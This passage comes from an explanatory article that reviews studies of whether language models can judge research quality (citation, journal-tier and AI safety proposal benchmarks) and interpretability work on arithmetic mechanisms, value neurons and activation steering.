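Transfer between fields was weaker. The copy trained only on computer science improved in other fields by a third to a half as much as the one trained on all fields. The smaller amount of data doesn't seem to be the reason, since the copy improved by 9.3 points in computer science itself, almost as much as the 10.1 points from the full data. The rest of the improvement in physics or mathematics therefore probably came from learning things specific to those fields. Two older Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, did about as well after training on computer science alone as after training on everything. But they started from lower scores, and some of their improvement may have come from learning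 to ignore the order of the options, which would help in any field.

The peer-review test used submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Tong and colleagues took only the top and bottom 10 per cent of each year's submissions by rating, so the two papers in a pair typically differed by about six points on a ten-point scale. The result shows that the model can tell very strong submissions from very weak ones, but most decisions about what to work on are between options closer in quality.

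### Quality or popularity

One argument for citations as a measure of quality is that they come from researchers, who are qualified to judge the work. Tong and colleagues cite David Hume's view that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Each citation is a small verdict from a researcher who found the paper worth mentioning, and a high count combines many such verdicts.

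Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to build up and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. Papers on a popular topic can also attract citations just because many people work on it. A judge that learned to prefer popular topics would predict citations well, but it would be relying on a surface cue, like the jargon and lists that mislead reward models.

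Tong and colleagues checked some of these possibilities. In one control, both papers in each of 541 pairs had the same computer scientist as an author and appeared in the same quarter and subfield. In another, they kept only the 245 pairs whose papers were about similar subjects, judging by a language model's numerical summaries of the abstracts. Training improved both newer Qwen models by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these tests, so author, institution and broad topic can't account for all of the improvement.

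Fashion can still matter within a broad topic. Two papers on training language models may have similar abstracts even though one concerns a technique that hundreds of groups have just adopted. The tests with other measures also don't show whether the judge learned to recognize quality or popularity. It improved on both online attention and reviewers' scores, which would be likely in either case.

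Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first. To test whether a judge has learned to recognise good research or only to predict citations, researchers could pair papers that specialists rated highly but few people cited with popular papers that the same specialists thought weak. A judge that picks the specialists' favourites would have learned a better standard than the citation-based labels it was trained on.

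This task also differs from research taste because an abstract usually reports what the researchers found, so the judge can prefer a paper because its results were good. Someone choosing a project doesn't yet know the results.

### Training on journals' decisions

Gong and colleagues turned papers from eight social sciences into short pitches that contained only the research question and its theoretical framing, without the methods, findings, authors or journal. Experts sorted each field's journals into four tiers, and the model had to predict from each pitch which tier of journal had published the paper. Each tier made up a quarter of the test, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

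For each field, the researchers fine-tuned small models on about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches labelled with the right tier. The best model's score in each field ranged from 55.0 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology. In management, they could also compare the models with people.

| Who judged the 120 management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model (4 billion weights) | 59.2% |
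| Majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
| Average of 11 leading models without this training | 31.1% |

Gong and colleagues attribute the model's lead to noise cancelling out across many reviewers. Individual reviewers barely agree. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their human raters scored between 0.03 and 0.05. But thousands of decisions by many reviewers contain a shared pattern, and a model trained on all of them can learn it without learning any one reviewer's quirks. Errors that most reviewers make, such as overrating a fashionable theory, don't cancel out, so the model learns those too.

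The comparison is somewhat unfair to the editors. The model had studied 4,479 management pitches with their answers, while the 48 editors and board members had no such practice, and each pitch received only about three ratings from them. Journals also decided after reading whole papers, so the editors may have judged the ideas well and still failed to guess where the finished papers appeared.

A model could also succeed by recognising journals. The management papers came from only 19 journals, and journals tend to specialise. If pitches about a certain workplace problem usually come from third-tier journals, the model can learn to put them in the third tier regardless of their merits. Gong and colleagues argue that surface cues don't explain the results, because three quite different models did well and badly in the same fields. This is good evidence that the pattern comes from the data,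 but different models can learn the same shortcut. A better test would use pairs of pitches from the same journal, ranked by its editors, or pitches on the same question from journals in different tiers.

Written reasoning didn't help. In management, reinforcement learning with reasoning worked less well than training the model to output the tier directly, and GPT-5.5 was no more accurate in any of the eight fields when it reasoned at length. Gong and colleagues see research taste as tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. That would explain why reasoning didn't help, but it's also possible that the models used topic as a shortcut, which needs no reasoning.

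### What safety researchers prefer

Experts can also judge the ideas directly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models predict experienced researchers' preferences among proposals for AI safety research. The work came out of a research programme at Anthropic.

The labels took several steps to make.

1. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, read 93 proposals by human researchers and wrote questions that could have prompted them. The team edited these and added some of its own, ending up with 45.
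2. Opus 4.6 wrote many new proposals in answer to each question, and the team kept three per question.
3. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. They also recorded how confident they were.
4. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
5. The team kept pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. It then limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92.

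The discussion and the filters mattered because researchers initially agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, they agreed 68 per cent of the time among strongly confident judgements. Mistakes, such as misreading a proposal, accounted for 17 per cent of the disagreements. In another 21 per cent, the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of finishing the work.

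Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the final labels 77 per cent of the time. The two proposals in a pair often answered different questions, and in many of those cases no other researcher had scored both, so the team compared scores that could come from two different people. The estimate ranges from 70 to 82 per cent depending on which pairs are left out. It also depends heavily on one person, who supplied about 40 per cent of the labels.

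A model could match researchers' labels more often than the 77 per cent rate at which two researchers agree. Suppose researchers share a standard and each independently follows it with probability *q*. Two researchers then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 0.77 when *q* is about 0.87. A model that always followed the standard would therefore match about 87 per cent of the labels.

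### Most models near chance

No model came close to that. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60 per cent, and the worst scored about 41 per cent. Baig and colleagues averaged accuracy over both orders of each pair, so guessing scores 50 per cent here, not 25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at other kinds of work.

With only 92 pairs, the scores are imprecise. The standard error for random guessing is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or about 5 percentage points, so 95 per cent of random guessers would score between roughly 40 and 60 per cent. Fable 5's score is at the edge of that range. If all 19 models tested had preferences unrelated to the labels and to one another, the chance of at least one reaching 60 per cent would be around 40 per cent. The true uncertainty is larger because the 92 pairs reuse the same 50 proposals.

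Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's result wasn't just luck. Its score rose from 48 per cent at its lowest reasoning setting to 60 per cent at its highest, and from 46 to 58 per cent when it had to score each proposal separately. But both tests use the same small set of labels, so they are weaker confirmation than a test on new pairs would be.

Fable 5 also did better when the two proposals in a pair answered different questions. Baig and colleagues report that it scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs of this kind. Given its overall score, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is worse than guessing.

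The reason seems to be a surface cue, how well a proposal appears to answer the question. The models could read instructions to judge each proposal's quality, not how well it answered the question. When both proposals answered the same question, the models still gave reasons based on the question 42 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for the other pairs. Removing the question improved their accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 points. These pairs are therefore natural conflict cases, in which the cue often favoured the weaker proposal and the models tended to follow the cue.

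The way the proposals were made may also have lowered the scores. Opus 4.6 wrote and graded 80 proposals for each question, and the team then narrowed them down in several rounds, mostly with the help of language models. This probably removed most of the faults that a language model can detect, leaving differences that the researchers noticed but the models had already missed once. Models might do better on a mixture of good and bad proposals written by people.

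Examples of the researchers' earlier judgements helped only some models. Baig and colleagues found that models given these examples often relied on simple heuristics, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. Similarly, in Sun and Saparov's study, worked examples helped only if they looked like the test.

### A score assembled from publication records

In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated a "true" rating for each paper instead of using human judges. They asked ten models to rate 300 published papers from physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and finance on a scale from 0 to 100. The "true" rating is a weighted sum of seven measures, including citations (29.5 per cent), the journal's standing (15.3 per cent) and the size and international spread of the team (10.1 per cent). These three measures,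 none of which is part of the idea itself, make up more than half of the total.

The models did poorly when they had only the title, the abstract and their own knowledge. Most improved when they could look up publication data. With this data, the best model, Qwen-3.8-Max, made errors that added up to 24 per cent of the sum of the true ratings, and its ranking of the papers correlated at 0.55 with the true ranking. But the data included each paper's citation count and journal, which help determine the true ratings, so the improvement shows mainly that models can use a database.

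The models' ratings had almost no correlation with the calculated ones, with or without the data, on the measures closest to the content of the ideas: conceptual innovation, novelty and the degree to which a paper broke with earlier work. But the formulas for these measures are rough proxies. The one for conceptual innovation, for example, uses the number of concepts and the span of topics that a database assigns to the paper. Gao and colleagues also derived the weights from 998 papers in quantum physics and applied them to every field. The weak correlations could therefore reflect a fault in the measures as easily as a lack of taste in the models.

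### Choosing the next project

Authors often end a paper by suggesting what to study next. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) used these suggestions to build 80 choices from 19 recent machine learning papers. For each choice, a model read a project's goal and results, then picked between a direction the project's authors recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper.

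As in the citation tests, a choice counted only if the model made it in both orders. The eight models agreed with the authors in 45.0 to 67.5 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They chose the other direction in both orders in 15.0 to 36.2 per cent of cases, and in the rest their choice changed with the order. Reporting these three outcomes separately distinguishes a model that disagrees with the authors from one that has no stable preference.

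Ten people tried 23 of the choices and agreed with the authors 61 per cent of the time. They saw each choice in only one order, so their score isn't directly comparable with the models' scores. A model whose choice changes with the order agrees with the authors in exactly one of the two orders, so its single-order score can be estimated by adding half of these cases to its stable agreements. This gives all eight models scores between 54 and 76 per cent. The models may therefore be about as good as people at this task, though the human sample was very small.

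Agreement with the authors is also weak evidence of taste. Always picking the option more similar in wording or content to the project description would match the authors' recommendation in 64 of the 80 choices, or 80 per cent, which is more than any model achieved. The models don't seem to have relied on this shortcut. When they consistently preferred the option the authors didn't recommend, the authors' option was the more similar one 77 per cent of the time, close to the 80 per cent across all choices.

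For 24 of the 80 choices, at least four of the eight models stably rejected the authors' suggestion, often in favour of scaling up the work or testing whether it generalised. Most of these preferences held when the question was reworded, and most held even when the models were asked what the authors would choose. This is evidence of a stable preference that several models share. It is unclear whether the preference is a good one, and Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' suggestions as correct. Authors may recommend the work they find most promising, but they may also recommend work they have no time to do themselves.

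### Proposing ideas

Researchers have to come up with ideas as well as choose between them. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models come up with ideas. They gave six models access to the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers that researchers published in 2026.

They compared the works that each document cites and the ideas it contains. For citations, they used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of works that two documents both cite divided by the number that at least one of them cites. If a proposal cites 20 works and a paper cites 30, and they have five in common, the similarity is 5/45, or 0.11. For ideas, a language model summarised each document under five headings, namely the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and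 the research plan. It then checked which of these matched. Rare matches count for more, because each heading has a weight of

*w* = −log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of human papers that match a similar human paper under that heading. A heading that half of the papers match has a weight of 1, and one that only 1 in 32 match has a weight of 5.

Human papers don't match one another closely either, so Zhong and colleagues used the match among the 2026 papers as the human level. On average, the models' proposals reached 26 per cent of that level for citations and 18 per cent for ideas. The proposals often addressed the same problems as the human papers, but much less often shared their approaches or plans. Collections up to 17 times larger didn't close the gap. More recent training didn't close it either, as models from before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than later models that might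 have seen the papers.

A model whose proposals don't match what people did may still have good judgment. Human researchers follow fashions and continue projects they have already begun, and at the end of 2025 many of them had unpublished results that no model could read. A proposal that nobody pursued might be an opportunity everyone missed. Zhong and colleagues tested this by having experts review proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest short in expected success, and those with ideas that no human paper shared did worst. At least some of the mismatch is therefore a difference in quality.

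Tong and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion when they used their citation judge as a reward model to train a second model to propose follow-ups to recent papers. For each paper, the second model wrote a group of ideas and the judge compared every pair. Each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. A panel of three leading language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5 per cent of the time.

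Most of this improvement didn't depend on training the judge on citations. When Tong and colleagues used the same small model as a judge without that training, the resulting ideas still won 73 per cent of the time. The panel predicted which idea would get more citations, the same task the judge was trained on. If all these models are biased towards certain topics or styles of abstract, training would teach the second model to produce them, and the panel would prefer the resulting ideas. Nobody carried out the ideas to see whether they worked.

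### Why the results differ

| Study | Task | Source of the right answer | Trained for the task? | Guessing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Choose between two abstracts | Citations | Yes | 25% | 82.7% (Qwen, 30 billion weights) |
| Tong and colleagues | Choose between two abstracts | Citations | No | 25% | 81.6% (GPT-5.4) |
| Gong and colleagues | Sort management pitches into four tiers | Journals | Yes | 25% | 59.2% (best model) |
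| Gong and colleagues | Sort management pitches into four tiers | Journals | No | 25% | 31.1% (average) |
| Trehan and Chopra | Choose between two next steps | Authors' suggestions | No | 25% | 67.5% (best model) |
| Baig and colleagues | Choose between two proposals | Safety researchers | No | 50% | 60% (Fable 5) |

How well models judge research ideas seems to depend most on where the right answers come from. Hundreds of thousands of papers have citation counts, and a model can learn patterns in those counts from ordinary text about which subjects are attracting interest. This would explain why GPT-5.4 did almost as well without special training as the Qwen model did with it. Experts' preferences are scarcer and noisier, and they concern ideas that nobody has written about before.

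Training matters more where ordinary text contains less of the answer. Books and websites rarely connect a bare research question with the rank of the journal that later publishes it, so untrained models were close to guessing. Training on a few thousand examples nearly doubled the score. The same might be true of safety proposals, but 92 pairs are too few to train on. It would be informative to test a judge trained on citations on those pairs. If it did much better than the model it started from, citations and experts' preferences would have something in common that a model can learn.

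Judging is also easier than proposing, because a judge can succeed by recognising a feature of the better option, while a model that proposes an idea has to produce the approach and the plan. Those are the parts in which the proposals differed most from human papers.

### How the four tests apply

The citation-trained judges partly pass the test of unlike cases, since training on computer science improved their choices in physics, mathematics and economics. Some of this improvement may come from greater consistency, and some from a cue that works in every field. Gong and colleagues' results in eight fields are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear, because the main ones come from separate models trained for each field.

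The test on conflict cases has not been met. The controls for author and topic remove some cues, but they don't create cases where citations and quality conflict. The clearest conflict cases are the 18 pairs of safety proposals that answered the same question, and in those the models followed the cue.

Nobody has stated the standard these judges apply. Gong and colleagues' fine-tuned models agreed with one another much more than people did, so the models had learned something in common, which could be one general standard or a long list of favoured topics. Krenn and Champion had the same difficulty with human ratings of how interesting ideas were.

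*Control over behaviour.* The studies compare models' answers with labels and don't show what inside a model produces those answers. Tong and colleagues' judge changed what a second model proposed only because they used the judge's choices as that model's reward.

A trained judge that passed all four tests would still not be a clear case of emergence, because its developers rewarded it for predicting citations or journal tiers. Models that nobody trained for the task are a better place to look. They predict citations well but mostly score at chance on safety proposals.

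## Measurements inside language models

A model trained to predict citations may pick the better of two papers for many reasons, and its answers alone don't reveal which. Researchers can look for the reasons in the model's activations. They have done this in most detail for arithmetic. More recently, they have done it for the model's own chance of success, which is closer to a judgement of quality.

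### Probes, interventions and their controls

A probe can show that a model contains some information, and an intervention can show that the information affects what the model does. Suppose a tiny network chooses between explanations and always picks the one with fewer words. For each explanation, it has one activation for the number of assumptions and another for the number of words. A probe could read the number of assumptions perfectly, but changing that activation would never change the network's choice, whereas changing the activation for words would.

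A probe can also calculate an answer that the model itself has not calculated. A language model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next, has thousands of entries, so a probe trained on few examples can usually fit those examples by chance. Even a probe that works on new examples may be calculating its answer from simpler information, such as the wording of a question.

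Researchers use several controls to check for this. They can train the same probe on random labels to see how well it does by memorising, or on an untrained network, as Jenner and colleagues did in their study of Leela, to see how much it gets from the input alone. They can also compare the probe with a simple baseline. If long questions tend to be hard, a probe that predicts whether a model will succeed has to do better than a prediction based only on question length.

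Interventions need controls because any large enough change will disrupt a model. Researchers therefore compare each intervention with a change of the same size in a random direction, or with the removal of the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Removing random neurons is a weak control because many neurons have little effect on any given task. A stricter control is to remove neurons that a probe has picked out for an unrelated purpose. Testing the damaged model on an unrelated task also helps to show whether the damage is specific.

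### A subtraction done by heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how four language models, with 6 to 70 billion weights, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They ran a model on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and copied the resulting activations one part at a time into the calculation for 226 − 68. If a part matters, copying its activations should make the model less likely to answer 158 or more likely to answer 38.

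When a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights solved subtraction problems, attention copied the two numbers and the minus sign to the end of the prompt. Neurons in the second half of the model's layers then produced the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to get the answers right.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern and raise the scores of answers that fit it. (A language model scores every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities.) One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to numbers with certain digits, numbers that leave a particular remainder when divided by 3 or 7, or pairs of equal numbers.

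A few neurons of this kind can be enough to identify the answer when combined, though no single one is. The table combines the real neuron for results between 150 and 180 with two invented ones, and assumes that each adds one point to every answer that fits its pattern.

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
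| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 160 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only 158 fits all three patterns, and removing any one of the neurons would leave 158 tied with a wrong answer. No neuron has to do the whole subtraction. For example, the neuron for the last digit could respond whenever the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 8.

For each of the four arithmetic operations, Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one type of pattern. A match required only a 60 per cent overlap between the problems that fit a pattern and those that activated the neuron most.

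The interventions are better evidence. When the researchers removed all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, while accuracy on other problems fell less. Removing the neurons whose patterns fitted a particular problem also reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose patterns didn't fit it.

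In one of the models, Pythia, the researchers could follow this mechanism through training. The heuristics accumulated gradually, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method. This differs from Nanda and colleagues' small networks, in which a general rule replaced memorised answers.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table. They acknowledge that they chose which types of pattern to look for, so they may have missed structures that people don't readily recognise. The models they studied also process a number like 226 as a single symbol, whereas the method children learn at school works on separate digits. A model that processes digits one at a time might learn something closer to that method.

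### More structured methods of addition

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that language models represent a number as a helix, which combines the number's position on several circles with its position along a line. Some of the middle layers build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. The helix has nine dimensions, one for the line and two for each of four circles, but in some layers it fitted the activations better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions.

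The study found a helix for the sum in three models and concluded that all three add by turning through angles, the "clock" method from research on modular addition. The evidence for the helix is stronger than the evidence for the clock method, because any method that gets the sum right could produce a helix for it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that even the small networks once thought to use the clock method don't use it.

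The helix and the bag of heuristics may also be two descriptions of one mechanism. A neuron for results ending in 8 responds to part of a circle on which the numbers repeat every ten, and one for results between 150 and 180 responds to part of the line. Nikankin and colleagues regard circular features as only part of the mechanism, because models also use many other patterns.

Other researchers have studied how language models handle digits and carrying. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports largely independent circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. Experiments that changed the circuit for one digit suggested that a separate mechanism handles carrying. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studied sums of several numbers and found that the model's activations clustered by the digit it was about to write. Each cluster split further by the amount carried from the previous column. The model often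 made errors when its activations fell between clusters.

Training can produce an explicit method of carrying. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on multiplication, with a blank space before each digit of the answer. The network used these spaces to represent the amount to carry. According to the study, this is consistent with the findings about heuristics, because the training data of large language models never forced them to carry systematically. If so, large models keep their shortcuts because their training contained too few cases in which the shortcuts failed, as the description-length argument suggests.

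### Value neurons

Xu and colleagues looked for the value of a model's current position, meaning its chance of reaching a correct answer from there. This value bears more directly on the choice between valid solutions than a method of addition does, since a method of addition isn't a standard for making that choice.

Their probe is a small two-layer network that takes the hidden state from one layer of the language model and outputs an estimate of value. They trained it by *temporal difference learning*, which compares each estimate with the one that follows:

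δ*ₜ* = γ*V*(*sₜ*) − *V*(*sₜ*₋₁).

*V*(*sₜ*) is the estimate after the model has written *t* tokens, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. At the end, the actual reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, replaces the next estimate. Suppose the probe's estimates are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, and the answer is correct. Ignoring the discount, the differences between each value and the next are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.4. Training adjusts the probe to reduce the sum of their squares, which is 0.26 here. Each estimate therefore moves towards the next one, and the last estimate moves towards the actual reward.

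Xu and colleagues tested the probe on hidden states from before the model began writing its answer. They measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the probability that the probe gives a higher estimate to a random question the model goes on to answer correctly than to a random question it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5.

Xu and colleagues then ranked the entries of the hidden state by the size of the probe's weights on them and discarded the lowest-ranked ones. The AUC stayed about the same even when less than 1 per cent of the entries remained. In a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, 1 per cent is about 36 of the 3,584 entries. They call the remaining entries *value neurons*. (Each is a single position in the hidden state that many parts of the network can write to, so it isn't a neuron in Nikankin and colleagues' sense.) These few entries are enough to predict value, but the discarded ones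 may also carry the information, since a model could store it in many places.

The predictions were modestly accurate, with an average AUC of 0.67 across four fairly small models and two sets of questions. The models' stated confidence gave an AUC of 0.52, and question length gave 0.62. For the smallest model, question length predicted success better than the value neurons on both sets, so some of what the probe detects may be a rough impression of how hard the question looks. The AUC was mostly above 0.8 when measured after the models had written their answers to another set of mathematics problems.

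### Removing the value neurons

To test whether these entries matter, Xu and colleagues set them to zero in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, one layer at a time. Before the change, the model solved 75.2 per cent of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The table shows its accuracy after the researchers set 1 per cent of the entries in one layer to zero, chosen in four ways. The "next-token" entries come from a probe with the same design but an unrelated task, predicting the next token. Wanda is a standard method for finding the most important parts of a network.

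| Layer | Value neurons | Random entries | Next-token entries | Chosen by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Removing the value neurons did far more damage than any of the controls. Removing them from layer 2 also lowered accuracy on two other sets of reasoning problems, from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent and from 82.2 to 66.2 per cent. Accuracy on factual questions changed little, rising by 3.6 points on one set and falling by 3.0 on another.

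Xu and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the neurons are specifically related to reward. But general damage to the model could produce much the same results, because a long chain of reasoning gives small errors more chances to accumulate than a short factual answer does. If the damage added a 0.2 per cent risk at each token of an error that ruins the answer, a 350-token solution would avoid such errors about half the time, while a five-token factual answer would avoid them 99 per cent of the time. A fairer test would use factual questions that need long answers.

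The value neurons may also overlap with entries whose activations are unusually large. Zeroing a large activation changes the hidden state more than zeroing a small one, whatever it represents. Xu and colleagues partly addressed this by removing several kinds of entries and weights already known to be unusually influential. The most damaging of these removals lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 9.4 points, while removing the value neurons in the same layer lowered it by 38.2.

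They still list the overlap as an unresolved problem, and they don't know whether probes trained on different samples of the model's answers would pick the same entries. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication but don't report its results.

The signal seems to exist before any training that rewards correct answers. Xu and colleagues compared the value neurons of a Qwen model before reinforcement learning with those of two models made from it by reinforcement learning. They listed the top 1 per cent in each model. Of the entries that appeared in either of two models' lists, about 28 or 29 per cent appeared in both, compared with 0.5 per cent expected by chance. But entries with large activations might also stay the same through further training, so the earlier doubt applies here too.

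Even if removing an entry specifically damages reasoning, the model may not use that entry as an estimate of value. A stronger intervention would raise or lower the estimate. If the model used the estimate to decide how to proceed, lowering it might make the model abandon a promising approach, and raising it might make the model persist with a hopeless one. Xu and colleagues suggest such targeted changes as a next step.

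### Signals of progress and error

A model's chance of success changes as it reasons, and Xu and colleagues also looked for a record of these changes. They had the model finish its answer several times from each paragraph break and counted the correct answers. If 3 of 10 answers are correct when the model continues from just before a paragraph and 8 of 10 when it continues from just after, the paragraph raised the estimated chance of success, or value, by 0.5.

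They trained another probe to predict changes larger than 0.3 in either direction, and again a small share of the entries was enough. They call these entries *dopamine neurons*, after the brain cells whose activity reflects the difference between expected and actual reward. The name is only an analogy. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues had already found representations in Llama 3 70B that closely matched temporal difference errors when the model solved simple reinforcement learning problems in its prompt.

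In Xu and colleagues' examples, one dopamine neuron peaks when the model finds a crucial step and dips when it makes a mistake. The overall result is less clear. Averaged over all layers of the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the measured changes.

The signal can still guide search. Xu and colleagues had three models write four versions of each paragraph and kept the one the probe rated highest. Average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent for keeping a random version and 67.3 per cent for keeping the one the model itself rated most likely to be correct. However, a separate program made these choices. If the model already made full use of the signal when it wrote, choosing by the probe's rating would improve accuracy less.

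### The right ranking and the wrong move

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models act on the values that probes can read. The tests used two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with 20 billion.

In the first task, the model moves one square at a time through a grid of 25 squares towards a goal, which it has 24 steps to reach. It can see only the four neighbouring squares, but its prompt lists every square it has already seen. The smaller Qwen model reached the goal on only 13 per cent of the maps and often moved back and forth between the same squares. Probes could usually reconstruct the whole known map from the models' activations, so the smaller model had kept track of the walls.

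Luo and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the value of each possible move, defined as the negative of the number of steps that would remain on the shortest known route. The second task, WebShop, is a simulated shopping site where the model has to find a product that matches a request. The researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product by running the model from that click 40 times and averaging its final rewards. The probe predicted which of two products had the higher value.

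The table shows how often the probe's readout and the model's own choice, or policy, picked the better option.

| Task | Model | Readout right | Policy right | Readout right but policy wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen, 7 billion | 97.9% | 41.4% | 58.3% |
| Grid | GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7% | 62.3% | 37.5% |
| Grid | Qwen, 32 billion | 98.2% | 64.2% | 34.2% |
| WebShop | Qwen, 7 billion | 84.3% | 48.7% | 43.9% |
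| WebShop | GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3% | 55.2% | 39.8% |
| WebShop | Qwen, 32 billion | 80.2% | 49.9% | 39.8% |

In the grid, the policy was right and the readout wrong in at most 1.8 per cent of states. This figure could not have been much higher, because the readout was wrong in only about 2 per cent of states.

The WebShop figures give no sign that the models choose products by the value that the probe reads. If they did, their mistakes should be more common where the readout is wrong. For the smaller Qwen model, the readout was right in 83 per cent of the cases where the model chose well and 86 per cent of the cases where it chose badly. The other two models don't show the expected link either.

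### Whether the model or the probe works out the ranking

Luo and colleagues compared their probes with simple formulas. In the grid, the formula was Manhattan distance, the number of steps to the goal if there were no walls. When a wall stands between the model and the goal, this formula still ranks moving towards the wall above taking the detour, while the readout usually ranks the detour higher. In WebShop, the formula scored each product by how many distinctive words it shared with the request. It did well, since a product that matches the requested features is usually a good choice.

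These baselines rule out the simplest surface cues, but they involve no training, while the probes were trained on many examples with the correct ranking. The prompt in the grid task also lists the known walls, so a probe might learn to combine wall positions into a ranking that the model never calculated. This is a serious possibility because the grid has only 25 squares.

A linear probe trained on the list of walls would show how much of the ranking a probe can compute without the model's activations. If it did as well as the probe trained on the activations, the model would have represented the walls, and the researchers' probe would have computed the ranking from them. "Represented but not used" would then be the wrong description.

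### Two kinds of steering

Luo and colleagues also changed the models' activations to try to make the policy follow the readout. In their first method, they made the smallest change to the hidden state that would raise the readout for the better option by a chosen amount. This had little effect on the models' choices.

Their second method, *Natural Value Transport* (NVT), starts from how hidden states differ when values differ. In the grid, the researchers compared prompts that were identical except that one square was free in one and blocked in the other. In WebShop, they compared two products on the same page. From many such comparisons, they estimated a table of numbers *B* such that

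Δ**h** ≈ *B*Δ**v**.

Δ**v** is the difference in value, and Δ**h** is the corresponding difference in the hidden state. To make an option look better, the researchers chose the Δ**v** they wanted and added the matching Δ**h**.

The methods can give different results because the direction that best measures a quantity may not be effective for controlling it. In a simplified example, two activations, *x* and *y*, both rise by 1 whenever the value rises by 1. A probe learns to read only *x* because *x* is less noisy, but the model's later layers use only *y*. Steering along the probe's direction raises *x*, which changes the probe's readout but not the model's choice. NVT raises both activations, so the choice can change.

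Luo and colleagues measured the effect as the change in the log-odds of the better option for each unit of steering strength. If the log-odds rose by 0.1 per unit, for example, steering with strength 8 would raise a 50 per cent preference for the better option to about 69 per cent. NVT had a fairly consistent positive effect in the later layers of all three models. Increasing the first method's changes to the same size as NVT's helped in some layers, but not consistently. Changes of this size in a random direction, or from a scrambled version of NVT, didn't reproduce the effect consistently.

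The direction of the change therefore matters, but it may not reflect value alone. Marking a square as blocked changes the model's representation of the wall as well as the value of moving towards it, so adding the whole difference might influence the model by adding information about a wall.

Steering also improved the models' results. On 100 new maps, the smaller Qwen model reached the goal 30 times instead of 14, the larger one 68 times instead of 59, and GPT-OSS-20B 64 times instead of 58. In WebShop, the average reward rose by 0.03 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, in the grid, the researchers replaced any move into a known wall or off the map with the valid move that the readout ranked highest, so some of the improvement may come from these replacements.

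Leela has a similar gap between value and action, since its value output sometimes rates a better move above the one it plays. A model that chooses the worse option may therefore still have information about which option is better.

### Expected success and standards of quality

A value signal indicates that an option looks good, but not which standard it meets. In the grid, a good option leaves few steps to the goal. In WebShop, it leads to a product that matches the request, and in mathematics, to a correct answer.

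Expected success can resemble a preference for simplicity. A model with a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step of a proof would complete a 2-step proof correctly about 98 per cent of the time and a 20-step proof about 82 per cent of the time. An accurate value signal would therefore be higher for the shorter proof, even though it doesn't measure simplicity. If the short proof depended on a difficult step that the model usually gets wrong, the signal would be higher for the long proof, although the short one would still be better by a principle of simplicity.

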